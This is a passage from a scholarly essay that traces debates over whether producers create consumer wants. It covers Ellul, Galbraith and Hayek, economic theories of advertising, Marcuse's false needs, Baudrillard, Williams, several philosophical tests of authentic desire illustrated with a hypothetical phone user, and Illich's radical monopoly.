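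Ellul answers the charge of determinism in his own foreword to the same edition. He says that he is describing large groups and major trends and does not deny that individuals have some inner freedom. He thinks that people were no less determined in the past, when taboos and rites bound them, but that different things determine them now. He offers his forecast as a probability and names three events that could prove it wrong: a general war could destroy technological society, an increasing number of people could become fully aware of the threat and decide to change course, or God could intervene.

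He then sets all three aside as matters that sociology cannot consider. This is reasonable for divine intervention but odd for resistance, since sociologists can study how many people resist and how often they succeed. Without that information, nobody can say how probable the forecast is. The possibility of resistance also conflicts with Ellul's account of propaganda, in which people cannot learn from experience what propaganda has done to them. If enough of them could become aware of it to change the course of history, human techniques must work less well than much of the book implies.

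Ellul might accept this, because he says he wrote the book to wake people up. He holds that people become free by overcoming necessity, and that the first free act is to recognise it. But he makes much stronger claims in the main text, including that no power on earth can withstand the pressures of technique. Readers who take the book as a warning have to discount these claims, and he gives little guidance on how far.

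Ellul also says little about who profits, and this is partly deliberate. "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did," he writes. His best evidence is that the United States and the Soviet Union used similar methods to fit workers to their jobs, although they disagreed about who should own the factories. This counts against blaming private profit alone. But managers in both countries were under pressure to raise output, which could explain the similarity even if technique is not autonomous.

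Ellul concedes that technique has to "pay off" in money, prestige or force, and that without these motives there would be no money for research. He also calls state action the deciding factor in atomic research, which governments funded generously because of the war. A defender of Ellul could reply that owners and officials learned to value efficiency from the same system as everyone else. But they still choose which methods to fund, partly for reasons other than efficiency, and this gives them more power over technique than his theory allows anyone.

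## Galbraith, Hayek and wants created by producers, 1958–1993

American critics of the 1950s examined the sellers who profit when people acquire new wants, about whom Ellul had little to say. The journalist Vance Packard, in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), reported that two-thirds of the country's hundred largest advertisers had run campaigns inspired by motivation research. Consultants in this field borrowed from psychiatry to look for buying motives that customers did not recognise or would not admit. When one agency asked people why they did not buy kippered herring, most said they disliked the taste, but 40% of those people had never eaten a kipper. An advertising executive said women would pay $2.50 for skin cream but no more than 25 cents for soap because soap was sold with the promise of making them clean, and the cream with the promise of making them beautiful.

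Women wanted to be beautiful before anyone sold them that cream. In stories like these, sellers find and use motives that people already had, which is easier than creating new ones. Packard also got much of his material from the researchers, who had an interest in seeming powerful. He says their results were still some way from infallible.

In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, Galbraith (1998) treats it as obvious that producers create wants and asks what follows for economics. If people want more goods only because firms produce more, he sees no reason to regard further production as urgent.

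### The dependence effect

Since the late nineteenth century, economists had accepted that the more of a good a person has, the less they gain from another unit. An extra loaf of bread could prolong a life in early nineteenth-century England, but it adds almost nothing where bread is plentiful. People also tend to buy the most important things first. Galbraith infers that extra production should matter less as a society gets richer.

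By his account, economists escaped this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different dates. A man once enjoyed having a roof that no longer leaked, and now he enjoys cable television. He has changed in the meantime, so nobody can prove that the second pleasure is smaller. Economists also took wants as given and did not ask where they came from. Galbraith thinks the refusal to compare offends common sense but is hard to refute, so he attacks the assumption about where wants come from. His argument runs as follows:

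1. More production is urgent only if the wants it satisfies are urgent.
2. A want cannot show that production is urgent if production created the want.
3. In a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies.
4. Therefore, in a rich society, wants increasingly fail to show that more production is urgent.

To support the second premise, Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. Anyone who found him the goods would deserve applause. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each purchase made them try harder, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

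Galbraith does not object to odd wants, and says a good case can be made for satisfying even frivolous or immoral ones. In his Econlib profile of Galbraith, the economist David Henderson notes that many people liked the book because they mistook it for an attack on conspicuous consumption.

The third premise covers two routes. The passive route is the emulation that Veblen described: "One man's consumption becomes his neighbor's wish." Galbraith adds that a society proud of its output judges people by what they own, so rising output means a person must own more to keep the same standing.

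In the active route, firms create wants through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith says that a firm launching a product has to plan its spending on creating demand as carefully as its spending on manufacture. He puts American advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he accepts that not all of it went on creating wants. He also argues that wants cannot be very urgent if advertisers have to awaken them, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This inference is weak, because someone with high blood pressure may feel well and still urgently need a treatment they have never heard of.

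Galbraith uses the term "dependence effect" for the way wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. He cautiously concludes from it that nobody can assume people are better off at a higher level of production. "It may be the same," he writes, because people have more wants as well as more goods. He also concludes, more boldly, that without advertising and salesmanship a substantial part of output would find no buyers and the last goods produced would have no value. This may be true of people who never saw the advertisements, but it does not establish what the goods are worth to those who did. For example, a family that would never have thought of buying a dishwasher without advertising may be very glad to have one.

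Galbraith also argues that production would not increase if firms stopped contriving wants. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), in a passage reprinted in Digital History's *Advertisements*, he suggests that people might otherwise have responded to abundance by losing interest in acquiring more. His claim that manufactured wants keep the system going needs evidence about total spending, since a campaign that only moves customers from one detergent to another does not support it.

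### Hayek's reply

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), the economist Friedrich Hayek accepts that people would not want most goods if they did not live among others who produce and enjoy them. He thinks the only innate wants are probably those for food, shelter and sex. But he argues that dismissing all other wants as unimportant would also dismiss "the whole cultural achievement of man".

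Hayek's main example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and he admits that his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools try to give children such tastes and even employ writers to help. If wants that arise from production have little value, then literature has little value, which Hayek considers absurd.

Galbraith had invited this reply by writing that urgent wants must be "original" with the person who has them. His story about the demons shows that his argument does not need this claim. If demons that a man did not breed give him a passion for silk shirts, the passion does not originate with him, but Galbraith would still give him the shirts. He objects only when the process that satisfies a want also creates it.

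Hayek's example is a problem even for this narrower claim, because writing novels does create a desire for novels. The second premise therefore cannot mean that such wants never justify production. The remaining point is that, to find out what a product adds to someone's life, one has to compare having both the want and the product with having neither. A reader of Austen is probably better off than she would be with no novels and no taste for them. A household that replaces a sound car because the neighbours have a new one may only recover the position it held before the neighbours bought theirs. Both purchases satisfy a want, so one cannot tell them apart by whether the buyer is satisfied at the time. Galbraith can make this point without criticising the wants themselves, whereas Marcuse soon afterwards called some needs false.

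Hayek also objects that phrases such as "production creates the wants" suggest that producers determine what people want. Every firm would like to do this, but its success depends on what its rivals do and on many other influences. The uncoordinated efforts of all producers are only one part of the environment that shapes taste. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers will want.

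The history of General Motors supports Hayek on this point. Galbraith wrote in 1967 that the company made about half of all American cars, so its designs set the fashion. Henderson reports that its market share had fallen to less than half that level by 2005. A company that could determine what people wanted would hardly have let this happen. However, other carmakers gained the share it lost, so the decline does not show whether carmakers as a group had made people want cars.

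The dependence effect could arise from emulation alone, without any firm being in control. Rival advertisements can also push in the same direction. Two car advertisements may cancel out in their effect on the choice of brand, yet both favour cars over trains or shorter working hours. Some advertising pulls the other way, as when banks promote saving, so only measurement could show the net effect. Hayek's objection therefore does much more damage to the claim that producers control people than to the claim that production changes what people want.

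He also points out that some Europeans used to go without enough food so that they could dress respectably. Their concern for appearances did not show that they had no use for more food. In the same way, a rich society may spend heavily on status while many of its members still have important needs that further production could help meet.

Galbraith wanted to shift resources towards public services, and Hayek read *The Affluent Society* as the latest argument for letting governments spend people's incomes for them. The dependence effect alone does not justify shifting resources in this way. Even if some private purchases add little to anyone's wellbeing, Galbraith still has to show that the public spending would add more.

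### How fast the standard rises

A simple model makes part of this dispute more precise. Let *y* be a society's output per person, and suppose that people judge what they have against a reference level *r*, the amount that counts as normal. Their wellbeing then depends on effective consumption, *y*/*r*. If the reference level rises with output according to *r* = *y*^θ, where θ measures how closely it follows output, then effective consumption is *y*^(1−θ).

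If θ is 0, the standard never moves and people get the full benefit of extra output. If θ is 1, the standard rises as fast as output and they get no benefit, which is the case Galbraith describes with "It may be the same". The table shows some values in between.

| θ | Rise in effective consumption when output doubles | Growth in output needed to double effective consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 times |
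| 0.5 | about 41% | 4 times |
| 0.8 | about 15% | 32 times |
| 1 | none | no amount is enough |

Neither man estimated θ. Hayek thought people usually exaggerate the importance of keeping up with the neighbours, which suggests a low value. Galbraith's cautious conclusion requires a value near 1, at least for the goods a rich society adds last. Between these extremes, growth still makes people better off, but by less than output figures suggest.

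People's eagerness to buy does not reveal the value of θ. If a single household doubles its income, the reference level hardly moves, so the household's effective consumption nearly doubles even when θ is 1. It therefore has good reason to work for the extra income. But if all households double their incomes, the reference level doubles too, and when θ is 1 none of them gains. They may even lose, because they gave up leisure, which the model leaves out.

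One value of θ is also unlikely to fit every good. A painkiller works just as well when the neighbours own some, but a large car bought to impress them works less well if they own one too. The model does not distinguish between emulation, advertising and getting used to things, all of which could raise the reference level.

A high θ would not mean that cutting production is harmless either, because the standard might rise quickly and fall slowly. If output halved while people's expectations stayed the same, effective consumption would also halve, whatever θ had been while output was rising. Rousseau had noticed this when he wrote that losing conveniences hurts more than having them pleases.

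### Advertising as persuasion and as information

Galbraith complained, with some justification, that economists ignored advertising because it did not fit their theory. Bagwell (2003) explains in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* that consumers with fixed preferences and perfect knowledge of prices and quality have no reason to respond to an advertisement. To explain why people do respond, economists had to change one of these assumptions or find another role for advertising, and their choice affected whether advertising looked harmful.

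Persuasive advertising changes buyers' tastes. Dorothea Braithwaite had studied such advertising in 1928 using consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. She measured that worth by buyers' tastes before the advertising, which she considered their true preferences. By that standard, a monopolist's advertising can benefit buyers only if it lowers the price, for example by increasing sales and so reducing production costs. Even then buyers may lose, because the advertising leads them to buy more than their original tastes would justify.

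Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found that the market produces too much taste-changing advertising, even when the extra monopoly profit counts as a benefit. The finding holds even if welfare is judged by the new tastes, which a defender of advertising can argue are just as real as the old. In an invented example, a firm sells 100 bottles of scent at $10 each, then spends $150 on a campaign that lets it sell the same number at $12. The firm gains $50 after paying for the campaign, but the extra $200 in revenue is only a transfer from its customers, who have as much scent as before. If the customers' new tastes set the value of the 100 bottles both with and without the campaign, the campaign has added no value and has used up $150 worth of work and materials.

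Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, pointed out a gap in this result. With more than one consumer, a campaign can change who buys. If some people come to love the scent and others lose interest, the same 100 bottles may go to people who, by the new tastes, value them more. Dixit and Norman leave out this gain because they assume that the bottles already went to the people who valued them most. The objection does not show that advertising is beneficial overall, but their conclusion cannot hold for every market with many buyers.

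Other economists argued that advertising mainly informs people. George Stigler of the University of Chicago showed in 1961 how it could reduce the searching buyers must do to find out who sells what, and at what price. Shoppers who know about a cheaper shop can go there, so informative advertising tends to make firms compete harder. On this account, people may learn from an advertisement about something they already had reason to want, without changing what they value.

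Many advertisements contain almost no facts. Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that even these can inform buyers indirectly. An efficient firm gains more from each new customer, so paying for advertising suggests that a firm offers a good deal. Similarly, a firm whose product pleases people gains more by reminding them of it, because they will buy it again. But Bagwell notes that bad products may be cheaper to make, so their sellers might gain the most from extra customers, and the inference would fail.

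Even truthful advertising can be excessive, because a firm may pay to win customers whom a rival would have served almost as well. Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro reached this result in 1984 for markets with a few competing firms, according to Creane and Manduchi's *Informative Advertising in Monopolistically Competitive Markets* (2019). Creane and Manduchi's own model has so many firms that each is negligible, and it produces too little advertising.

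### Advertising with fixed tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) reject Galbraith's account by name. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Advertising seems to contradict this, since after a campaign people buy things they did not buy before.

They answer that people ultimately want things like health, prestige or the enjoyment of music rather than market goods, and produce these things for themselves from goods, time and knowledge. In the simplest version, a household that buys *x* units of a good gets *Z* = *g*(*A*) × *x* of what it ultimately wants, where *g*(*A*) is the yield it expects from each unit, which rises with advertising, *A*. If each unit of the good costs *p*, one unit of what the household ultimately wants costs *p*/*g*(*A*).

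Suppose a necklace costs $100 and gives its owner one unit of prestige. If advertising convinces her that it gives 1.25 units, the price of a unit of prestige falls from $100 to $80. She may now buy more jewellery, although she cares about prestige exactly as much as before.

Stigler and Becker say that the household's belief about the yield may be correct or incorrect. A necklace is prestigious if everybody believes it is, but whether a pill prevents colds does not depend on what its buyers believe. Someone who buys a useless pill wastes her money even though her tastes have not changed. Fixed tastes therefore do not guarantee that advertising benefits anyone.

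Stigler and Becker treat acquired tastes in the same way. A person who listens to a lot of good music becomes better at appreciating it, so each hour yields more enjoyment and they may listen more. Hayek's fondness for Austen would then be a skill he had built up, not a change in his underlying tastes. Heroin has the reverse effect, since past use reduces the euphoria a given amount produces, and users may take more while enjoying it less. Stigler and Becker conclude that a user who accurately foresaw these effects would be worse off if someone prevented them from using the drug. This conclusion depends heavily on that foresight, which many users presumably lack.

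Stigler and Becker acknowledge that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they ask economists to judge it by how much it explains. It is hard to see how any purchase could count against it, because if someone starts buying a product after seeing an advertisement, an economist can always say that the buyer now expects more from it. To distinguish this from a change of taste, researchers would have to measure the buyer's beliefs separately. Bagwell similarly complains that the predictions of such models often depend on assumptions about household production that nobody can observe.

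Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, keep tastes fixed in another way, by treating an advertisement as something people consume alongside the product. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares advertisements and products to films and popcorn, each of which makes people want the other more. Nobody says that a film changes viewers' tastes when it makes them want popcorn, and he and Becker see no reason to say that an advertisement changes tastes when it makes people want a product.

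An advertisement can be a good, which people would pay to see, or a bad, which they would have to be paid to put up with. When it is a good, a monopolist may supply too little of it, because the firm cannot collect everything the advertisement is worth to viewers. Bagwell explains that this happens when more advertising would not raise the product's price. In general, Becker and Murphy find that there can be too much or too little advertising, depending on several conditions.

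Becker and Murphy think that many television and radio advertisements are "bads", meaning that they lower viewers' wellbeing. Such advertisements make people anxious, envious of others' success or guilty about their children, yet increase demand for the product. This view is surprisingly close to Galbraith's. Suppose that an advertisement lowers a viewer's wellbeing by three units and buying the product restores two. She is right to buy it once she has seen the advertisement, but she would have been better off with neither. Production has filled a void that it created, as Galbraith said, although her tastes have not changed.

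Becker and Murphy reply that broadcasters compensate viewers for sitting through advertisements by offering entertaining programmes. If the programme is worth more than one unit to this viewer, she is better off overall. This reply works when people can choose whether to accept the exchange and know roughly what they will give up. It does not cover Bagwell's example of an offensive advertisement on the side of a passing bus, which pedestrians cannot avoid seeing and which gives them nothing in return.

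## Marcuse and the dispute over false needs, 1964–1990s

Marcuse argued that some needs are false even when the people who have them are sincere and enjoy satisfying them. He was criticising what people want, whereas Becker and Murphy could explain how an advertisement might leave a viewer worse off without criticising anything she wanted. Marcuse's argument grew out of an earlier essay on how people reason in an industrial society.

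### Technological rationality

Marcuse (1941), in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, begins with the sixteenth- and seventeenth-century ideal that rational people should work out for themselves how people ought to live, and reject any custom or authority that conflicted with their conclusions. The ideal suited an economy in which people's success depended largely on their own efforts. But competition favoured the most mechanised firms, which came to dominate the weaker ones. Most people ended up doing tasks that someone else had defined, and being rational came to mean finding the most efficient way to reach a goal they had not chosen. Marcuse calls this way of thinking technological rationality.

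Marcuse's example is a man driving to a distant place. He picks his route from a map, and towns, lakes and mountains become obstacles to drive around. Signs point out what to look at, parking spaces are provided where the view is best, and giant advertisements show him when to stop for a drink. All of this is for his comfort and safety, and he gets what he wants. He does best by following the directions, and would look like a crank if he insisted on going his own way.

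Nobody lies to this driver or threatens him, so he illustrates the idea better than a victim of propaganda would. But Marcuse concedes that others have done the driver's thinking for him "perhaps for the better". A man who lets the signs choose his route may be saving his attention for a decision he cares about more. To establish a loss of personal autonomy, Marcuse has to show that the habit of compliance spreads beyond driving to the rest of life. He says it has reached offices, schools and entertainment, but supports this mainly by quoting other theorists, including Veblen and Mumford.

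Marcuse uses "critical rationality" to mean the older habit of judging a society by the principle of autonomy that it professes. He thinks this habit weakened partly because the opposition changed. Trade unions and workers' parties could defend their members only by building large organisations, which came to share the outlook of the industries they opposed.

Unlike Ellul, Marcuse does not think that technique develops by its own requirements. He holds that it can promote "authoritarianism as well as liberty", and that Nazi Germany used highly efficient methods to keep people frightened and poor. He notes that firms shelve inventions that would interfere with profitable sales. Ellul sees such cases as a sign that technique will crush capitalism, while Marcuse sees them as evidence that the pursuit of profit determines which inventions people get.

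### Comfort and false needs

Two decades later, Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) described life in the advanced industrial countries as "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". Industry seemed able to satisfy more and more of people's needs. Anyone who opposed such a system appeared to be making trouble for no purpose, and might suffer for it.

Marcuse argues that goods bring habits and attitudes with them. For instance, a family that buys a house in the suburbs may need a car, and then a second income to pay for both. It then has good reason to fear anything that might disturb the economy. People, he says, "find their soul in their automobile, hi-fi set, split-level home, kitchen equipment". Control then works through needs they experience as their own, so they have little reason to resist it.

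Marcuse called their way of life good, much better than before, and thought this was why it hindered larger change. He believed that automation could eventually satisfy everyone's vital needs with very little work, but that people kept working long hours partly because they had acquired needs for wasteful goods and for amusements that soothed them after work.

Marcuse's complaint depends on comparing the life people had with one that was technically possible. If automation could not yet have freed people from most work in 1964, many of the hours they worked were needed to provide food and housing. Marcuse says the available resources "are calculable", but he does not calculate them.

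Marcuse defines false needs as those "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression", and says they perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He includes most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest, many of which would ordinarily be called wants. Satisfying them may be very gratifying, but he calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness" because the pleasure keeps people from seeing what is wrong with their society and how they might put it right. For Marcuse, only vital needs, for food, clothing and housing at the standard a society can reach, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

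This definition covers both where a need comes from and what it does, and a need can meet one condition without the other. Factory owners who want skilled labour may pay for evening classes and so give their workers a love of reading that later makes them harder to manage. A taste for bullying can perpetuate misery even if nobody instilled it. If a false need has to meet both conditions, Hayek's argument from learned wants does not refute Marcuse, since people can learn to love Austen without serving anyone's interest in repressing them. But a critic who calls a need false must then also show who gains from it, and that people would not have it, or would have less of it, if nobody gained.

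Marcuse concludes that if a worker and his boss watch the same television programme and visit the same resort, workers now share the needs that preserve the existing order. But the worker may just have more money than his father had. To test this, researchers would have to find out whether workers who acquire these tastes become less willing to strike, or less interested in shorter hours, than similar workers who do not.

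### Who may judge

Marcuse argues that no tribunal could have the authority to decide which needs are false. Individuals must decide for themselves, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". While others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer is not really theirs.

Marcuse's argument looks circular. People's answers about which needs are false count only if those people are free, and they are free only if nobody has manipulated their needs. But to tell whether their needs have been manipulated, one must already be able to recognise a false need, which is what their answers were supposed to make possible.

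Marcuse's definition of false needs is not circular. It classes a need as false because of the interests that imposed it and the harm it perpetuates, and researchers could study both without asking people which needs are false. The circularity arises when Marcuse makes free individuals the final judges. He could have avoided it by specifying independent conditions for freedom, such as a short working week, accurate information and a year without advertising. If people still wanted the split-level home under those conditions, he would have had to accept that the need was their own.

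But he makes a test like this very hard to pass. He says that people were already "preconditioned receptacles of long standing" before radio and television reached them, so a year without advertising would prove little. He even says that liberation "always replaces one system of pre-conditioning by another". Some kinds of conditioning must therefore be compatible with freedom, or nobody could ever give the answer he is waiting for. He does not explain which kinds.

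In *Liberation from the Affluent Society*, Marcuse acknowledges a practical version of the problem, which he calls a "vicious circle". People can become free only by abolishing the institutions that repress them, but they will not do so unless they already feel a need for freedom. *The End of Utopia* (1967) adds that repressive needs can survive a revolution, so that people rebuild the old society under new leaders. When a listener asked what forces could bring about change, Marcuse said that nobody could give a prescription, but he mentioned students and European workers whom the system had not yet absorbed.

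People sometimes escape practical circles like this gradually. For example, a union wins a shorter working day, its members have more time to think, and they begin to want other things. Marcuse does not rely on gradual change, because he thinks that piecemeal improvements leave the system as a whole intact and that freedom requires a break with it.

### Paternalism and the missing criterion

A review in The New York Review of Books found elitism implied in *One-Dimensional Man* and explicit in Marcuse's later political theory. If most people cannot feel their true needs, a minority that includes Marcuse must voice these needs for them and rescue them.

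Marcuse anticipated part of this objection. He calls any tribunal that decided which needs people may satisfy "reprehensible". Thinking that a friend would be better off without some craving does not give anyone the right to take its object away. He also doubts that a society that manages its own population so thoroughly has the right to ridicule the idea of imposing reason on people. Still, he judges most of the leisure of millions of people without asking them, and he offers no safeguard against followers who might act on such judgements.

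Even a modest critic would need a standard for telling true needs from false ones. Marcuse judges needs by whether they serve the fullest development of all individuals that the best use of resources would allow. By this standard, food for the hungry ranks above a third television, but the standard is much less help with ordinary goods. Marcuse wonders whether one can really distinguish the car as a nuisance from the car as a convenience.

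The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Utopianism and Manicheism*, calls Marcuse's moral theory "tentative and inchoate" and finds that its idea of a full life relies largely on Freud's late theory of the instincts. Marcuse sometimes appeals to biology, as when he says that people have an organic need for privacy, quiet and beautiful surroundings. But he also says that all human needs are historical and can change. If so, biology alone cannot settle which needs are true.

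### Baudrillard and Williams

In *The Consumer Society* (1970), the sociologist Jean Baudrillard argues that consumers' own satisfaction gives no basis for separating genuine needs from artificial ones. He thinks people who enjoy television or a second home experience real freedom, and that only a moralising intellectual would call it alienation. His objection is aimed at Galbraith but also applies to Marcuse. He goes too far, however, in claiming that nobody experiences these things as alienation, since some people cancel a subscription, renew it within a week and dislike themselves for it.

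Baudrillard agrees with his opponents that industry produces needs, but he thinks it produces a general capacity to consume rather than a separate need for each product, such as washing machines, much as nineteenth-century industry turned country people into a general supply of labour. Buying on credit, for instance, teaches people to budget and plan ahead.

Baudrillard also distinguishes a washing machine's function from its meaning. A household needs that kind of machine to wash clothes, but it could buy many other things to show that it is comfortable or respectable. He suggests that people mainly want to mark their difference from others, so no particular purchase can satisfy them for long. Veblen had reached a similar conclusion, but he explained it by individual motives, while Baudrillard compares consumption to a language that exists before any particular speaker.

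At this stage he still allows that needs exist in every society. Baudrillard (1981), in *Beyond Use Value*, makes the stronger claim that needs are only an effect of exchange value, the value goods have in trade. He finds complaints about "artificial needs" simplistic because, in his view, there is no underlying reality for the system to distort. If he is right, needs cannot be divided into true and false.

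But people without water die whatever their society believes about needs. Baudrillard's claim is more plausible if it is about how people think of themselves. A medieval villager may not have seen himself as a private individual with needs that products could meet. Even so, the claim undermines his own criticism. In the earlier book he calls consumption a constraint and says hunter-gatherers knew a true affluence that industrial societies have lost. Both judgements require some idea of what people are missing.

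In *The Magic System*, written around 1960, the critic Raymond Williams keeps the idea of human needs and faults what people are offered to satisfy them. He argues that modern society is "not materialist enough". If people simply wanted useful objects, beer would be enough without the promise that drinking it proves them manly, young in heart or neighbourly. Advertisers sell such meanings with the object because the object alone does not sell well enough.

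Williams calls this magic and admits it works up to a point. People who have learned the same meanings do treat the owner of the right car with more respect. But he thinks it also hides needs that shopping cannot meet, such as the need for schools, hospitals, roads and quiet. He therefore prefers to speak of users of goods, who may need all these things, rather than consumers, who ask only for enough goods at a tolerable price.

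On this account, respect and company are genuine needs, and the question is whether beer or a car can satisfy them. This question is easier to investigate than whether a need is false. A researcher could check whether buyers end up less lonely than similar people who did not buy. Some might, since people who buy beer in a pub often drink it with others.

Following the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, Kline and Leiss (1978) argue in *Advertising, Needs, and "Commodity Fetishism"* that useful things also carry meanings in every culture. The differences between men's and women's clothes, for example, express ideas about the sexes. By this argument, beer would still carry meanings without advertising.

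They also reject the usual radical view that false needs keep workers from demanding socialism, but they still criticise consumption. A critic can do this without calling anyone's needs false, using figures such as those they cite from the economist Tibor Scitovsky. He reported that real income per person in the United States rose by 62% between 1946 and 1970, while the share of people calling themselves very happy hardly changed. This would be expected if people's standards for judging their lives rose about as fast as output, though a survey with three possible answers could miss small gains.

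Marcuse's defenders can reply that contentment was always part of his theory. Agger (1988) argues that mature capitalism protected itself by sending alienation "ever deeper into the depths of personality and instinct", where it would sustain endless consumption. On this view, Baudrillard's happy television viewer is not a counterexample. Anyone who takes reported satisfaction at face value must also accept it from a contented slave, or from the assembly-line workers who, Ellul thought, had been adjusted by their jobs.

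The reply shows that viewers' happiness does not refute Marcuse, but it does not support him either, because free people who liked television would also be happy.

### Tests that avoid the word "false"

Several later philosophers and social scientists proposed ways of judging desires and needs without first reforming the whole of society. Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but does not want that craving to move him to act, while a willing addict has the same craving and would not wish it away. Frankfurt treats a desire as a person's own, roughly, when the person wants it to guide their behaviour.

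This test lets the person concerned decide and avoids paternalism. But Frankfurt does not think it matters how the person came to endorse the desire. A desire would pass even if a company had taught people both to want its product and to admire themselves for wanting it.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examines one suspicious way in which desires arise. He calls a preference adaptive when it has changed, without the person intending it, to fit what is available, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Deliberately learning to live within one's means does not count. One sign of adaptation is that the preference changes back when more options appear, so offering Ellul's workers another job at the same pay would help show whether their preferences were adaptive. However, advertisers usually try to make people want more, not less, so Elster's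 test misses much of what worried Marcuse.

John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) covers more kinds of influence. He asks whether a person would have resisted the process that gave them a desire if they had paid attention to it at the time. Their reflection must be reasonably rational, without self-deception, and free from influences that prevent people from reflecting at all. Marcuse's problem partly returns, because someone has to decide when reflection is free enough, but Christman can look for specific obstacles, such as hypnosis or extreme fear, without having to wait for a free society.

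In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough ask what people must have to avoid serious harm, rather than what they desire. They argue that everyone needs physical health and enough autonomy to make informed choices, because people who lack these cannot participate fully in any society. The things that satisfy these needs vary from place to place, but Doyal and Gough list general requirements that apply everywhere, including nutritious food, adequate housing, economic security and close relationships. This gives them something like the criterion that Marcuse lacked, and governments can measure much of it, but it cannot be used to determine whether a person's desire for something beyond these needs is really their own.

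### One hundred checks a day

Suppose a woman called Nora checks her phone 100 times a day. Twenty of those checks are for work, because her employment agency posts shifts in an app and gives each one to whoever answers first. Nora used to want fixed hours, but no local employer offered them, and without noticing she came to prefer being on call. When a friend points out the change, she thinks it was a sensible way to cope.

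The other 80 checks are glances at a social media feed. Nora likes being a person who keeps up with things, and she can leave the phone in a drawer when she goes on holiday. She does not know that the company tested different kinds of notification until it found those that brought her back most often, and she would have resisted this if she had known.

| Test | Preference for on-call work (20 checks) | Desire to look at the feed (80 checks) |
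|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she endorse it? | Yes | Yes |
| Elster: did it adapt to a lack of options? | Yes | No |
| Christman: would she accept how it arose? | Yes | No |
| Doyal and Gough: do the checks serve a basic need? | Yes, through her income | No |

Frankfurt finds nothing wrong with either desire, because Nora is happy to act on both. Elster would be suspicious of her liking for on-call work, which grew only because she could not get anything else, but not of her desire to check the feed, which she is free to ignore. Christman would accept her liking for the work but object to her desire to check the feed, since she would have resisted the way the company produced it. Marcuse would probably call that desire a false need, but to meet his own definition he would have to show that her glances at the feed perpetuate toil or misery, not only that they earn the company money.

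If Nora wanted to stop looking at the feed and kept failing, Frankfurt would no longer regard the desire as her own. Doyal and Gough would become concerned if the glances made her lose sleep or fall ill. If the feed had also taught her to admire people who keep up with things, Frankfurt's verdict would stay the same, but Christman would want to know whether she accepted that influence too. None of these verdicts depends on the number 100, so researchers could not tell which checks were a problem just by counting them.

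Doyal and Gough's verdict on the work checks also does not depend on Nora's feelings. Even if she came to hate being on call, she would still have to look at the phone, because a colleague who answered sooner would get the shift. She needs the income, and she needs the phone only because the agency hands out work through it. If the agency went back to a printed rota, she could leave the phone at home.

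## Needs that arise from dependence on machines, 1973–1990s

Nora needs a phone because of how her agency hands out work, whether or not she wants one. The social critic Ivan Illich argues in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that an industrial product can become compulsory even if no law requires it.

### Radical monopoly

In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls a market. Illich says that if Coca-Cola had such a monopoly over soft drinks in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink beer or water. He calls a monopoly radical when one type of product becomes the only practical way to meet a need that people used to meet for themselves, even if many companies compete to sell that product.

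Cars have a radical monopoly wherever people can no longer get around on foot or by bicycle, which Illich thought was practically true of Los Angeles. Once most people drive, planners run motorways between neighbours, and doctors stop visiting the sick because vehicles can take patients to hospital. "Cars create distance," he writes, and people then need cars to cover it. Someone who hates driving and has never seen a car advertisement will still need a car if the nearest shop is five miles away along a road with no pavement.

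Illich thinks this happens when planners rearrange a place for the people who already have a faster vehicle, which then forces everyone else to use one too. In the 1930s, slow trucks on Mexico's dirt roads could carry a farmer and his pig to market. After 1945, money went into highways between the major centres, and the old trucks vanished from most areas. The farmer then had to take a bus without his pig, or sell the pig to a trucker who worked for a meat merchant.

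Shoes are a simpler case. Many Latin Americans walked well barefoot or in sandals until schools, employers and public services in some countries began to turn away people without shoes. Illich says that nobody had conspired with the shoe industry to cause this. But officials and employers made the rule and could have repealed it in a day, whereas a town laid out for drivers takes much longer to change.

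A decline in doing things for oneself can have causes other than radical monopoly. Illich reports that owners built 32% of one-family homes in Massachusetts in 1945 and only 11% in 1970, and he blames unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets. Americans also grew richer over those years, and some may have been glad to pay a builder. To show a radical monopoly, Illich would need to find people who wanted to build their own homes but could not.

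*Three Species of Technological Dependency* (Gerrie, 2008) compares three other explanations of why people so seldom challenge technology. In Gerrie's reading, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan likened dependence on technology to an addiction or habit, Marcuse to a bribe, and Ellul to a religious cult. All three explanations concern people's states of mind, whereas Illich's concerns a lack of alternatives. A resident of Los Angeles could be free of all three influences and still have no way to get to work except by car.

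### How fast a car really goes

In *Energy and Equity* (1973), Illich argues that cars are also much slower than they seem. He divides the distance that a "model American male" drives in a year by all the time he devotes to his car:

| Quantity | Illich's figure |
|---|---|
| Time devoted to the car | 1,600 hours a year |
| Distance driven | 7,500 miles a year |
| Effective speed | 7,500 ÷ 1,600, or about 4.7 miles per hour |

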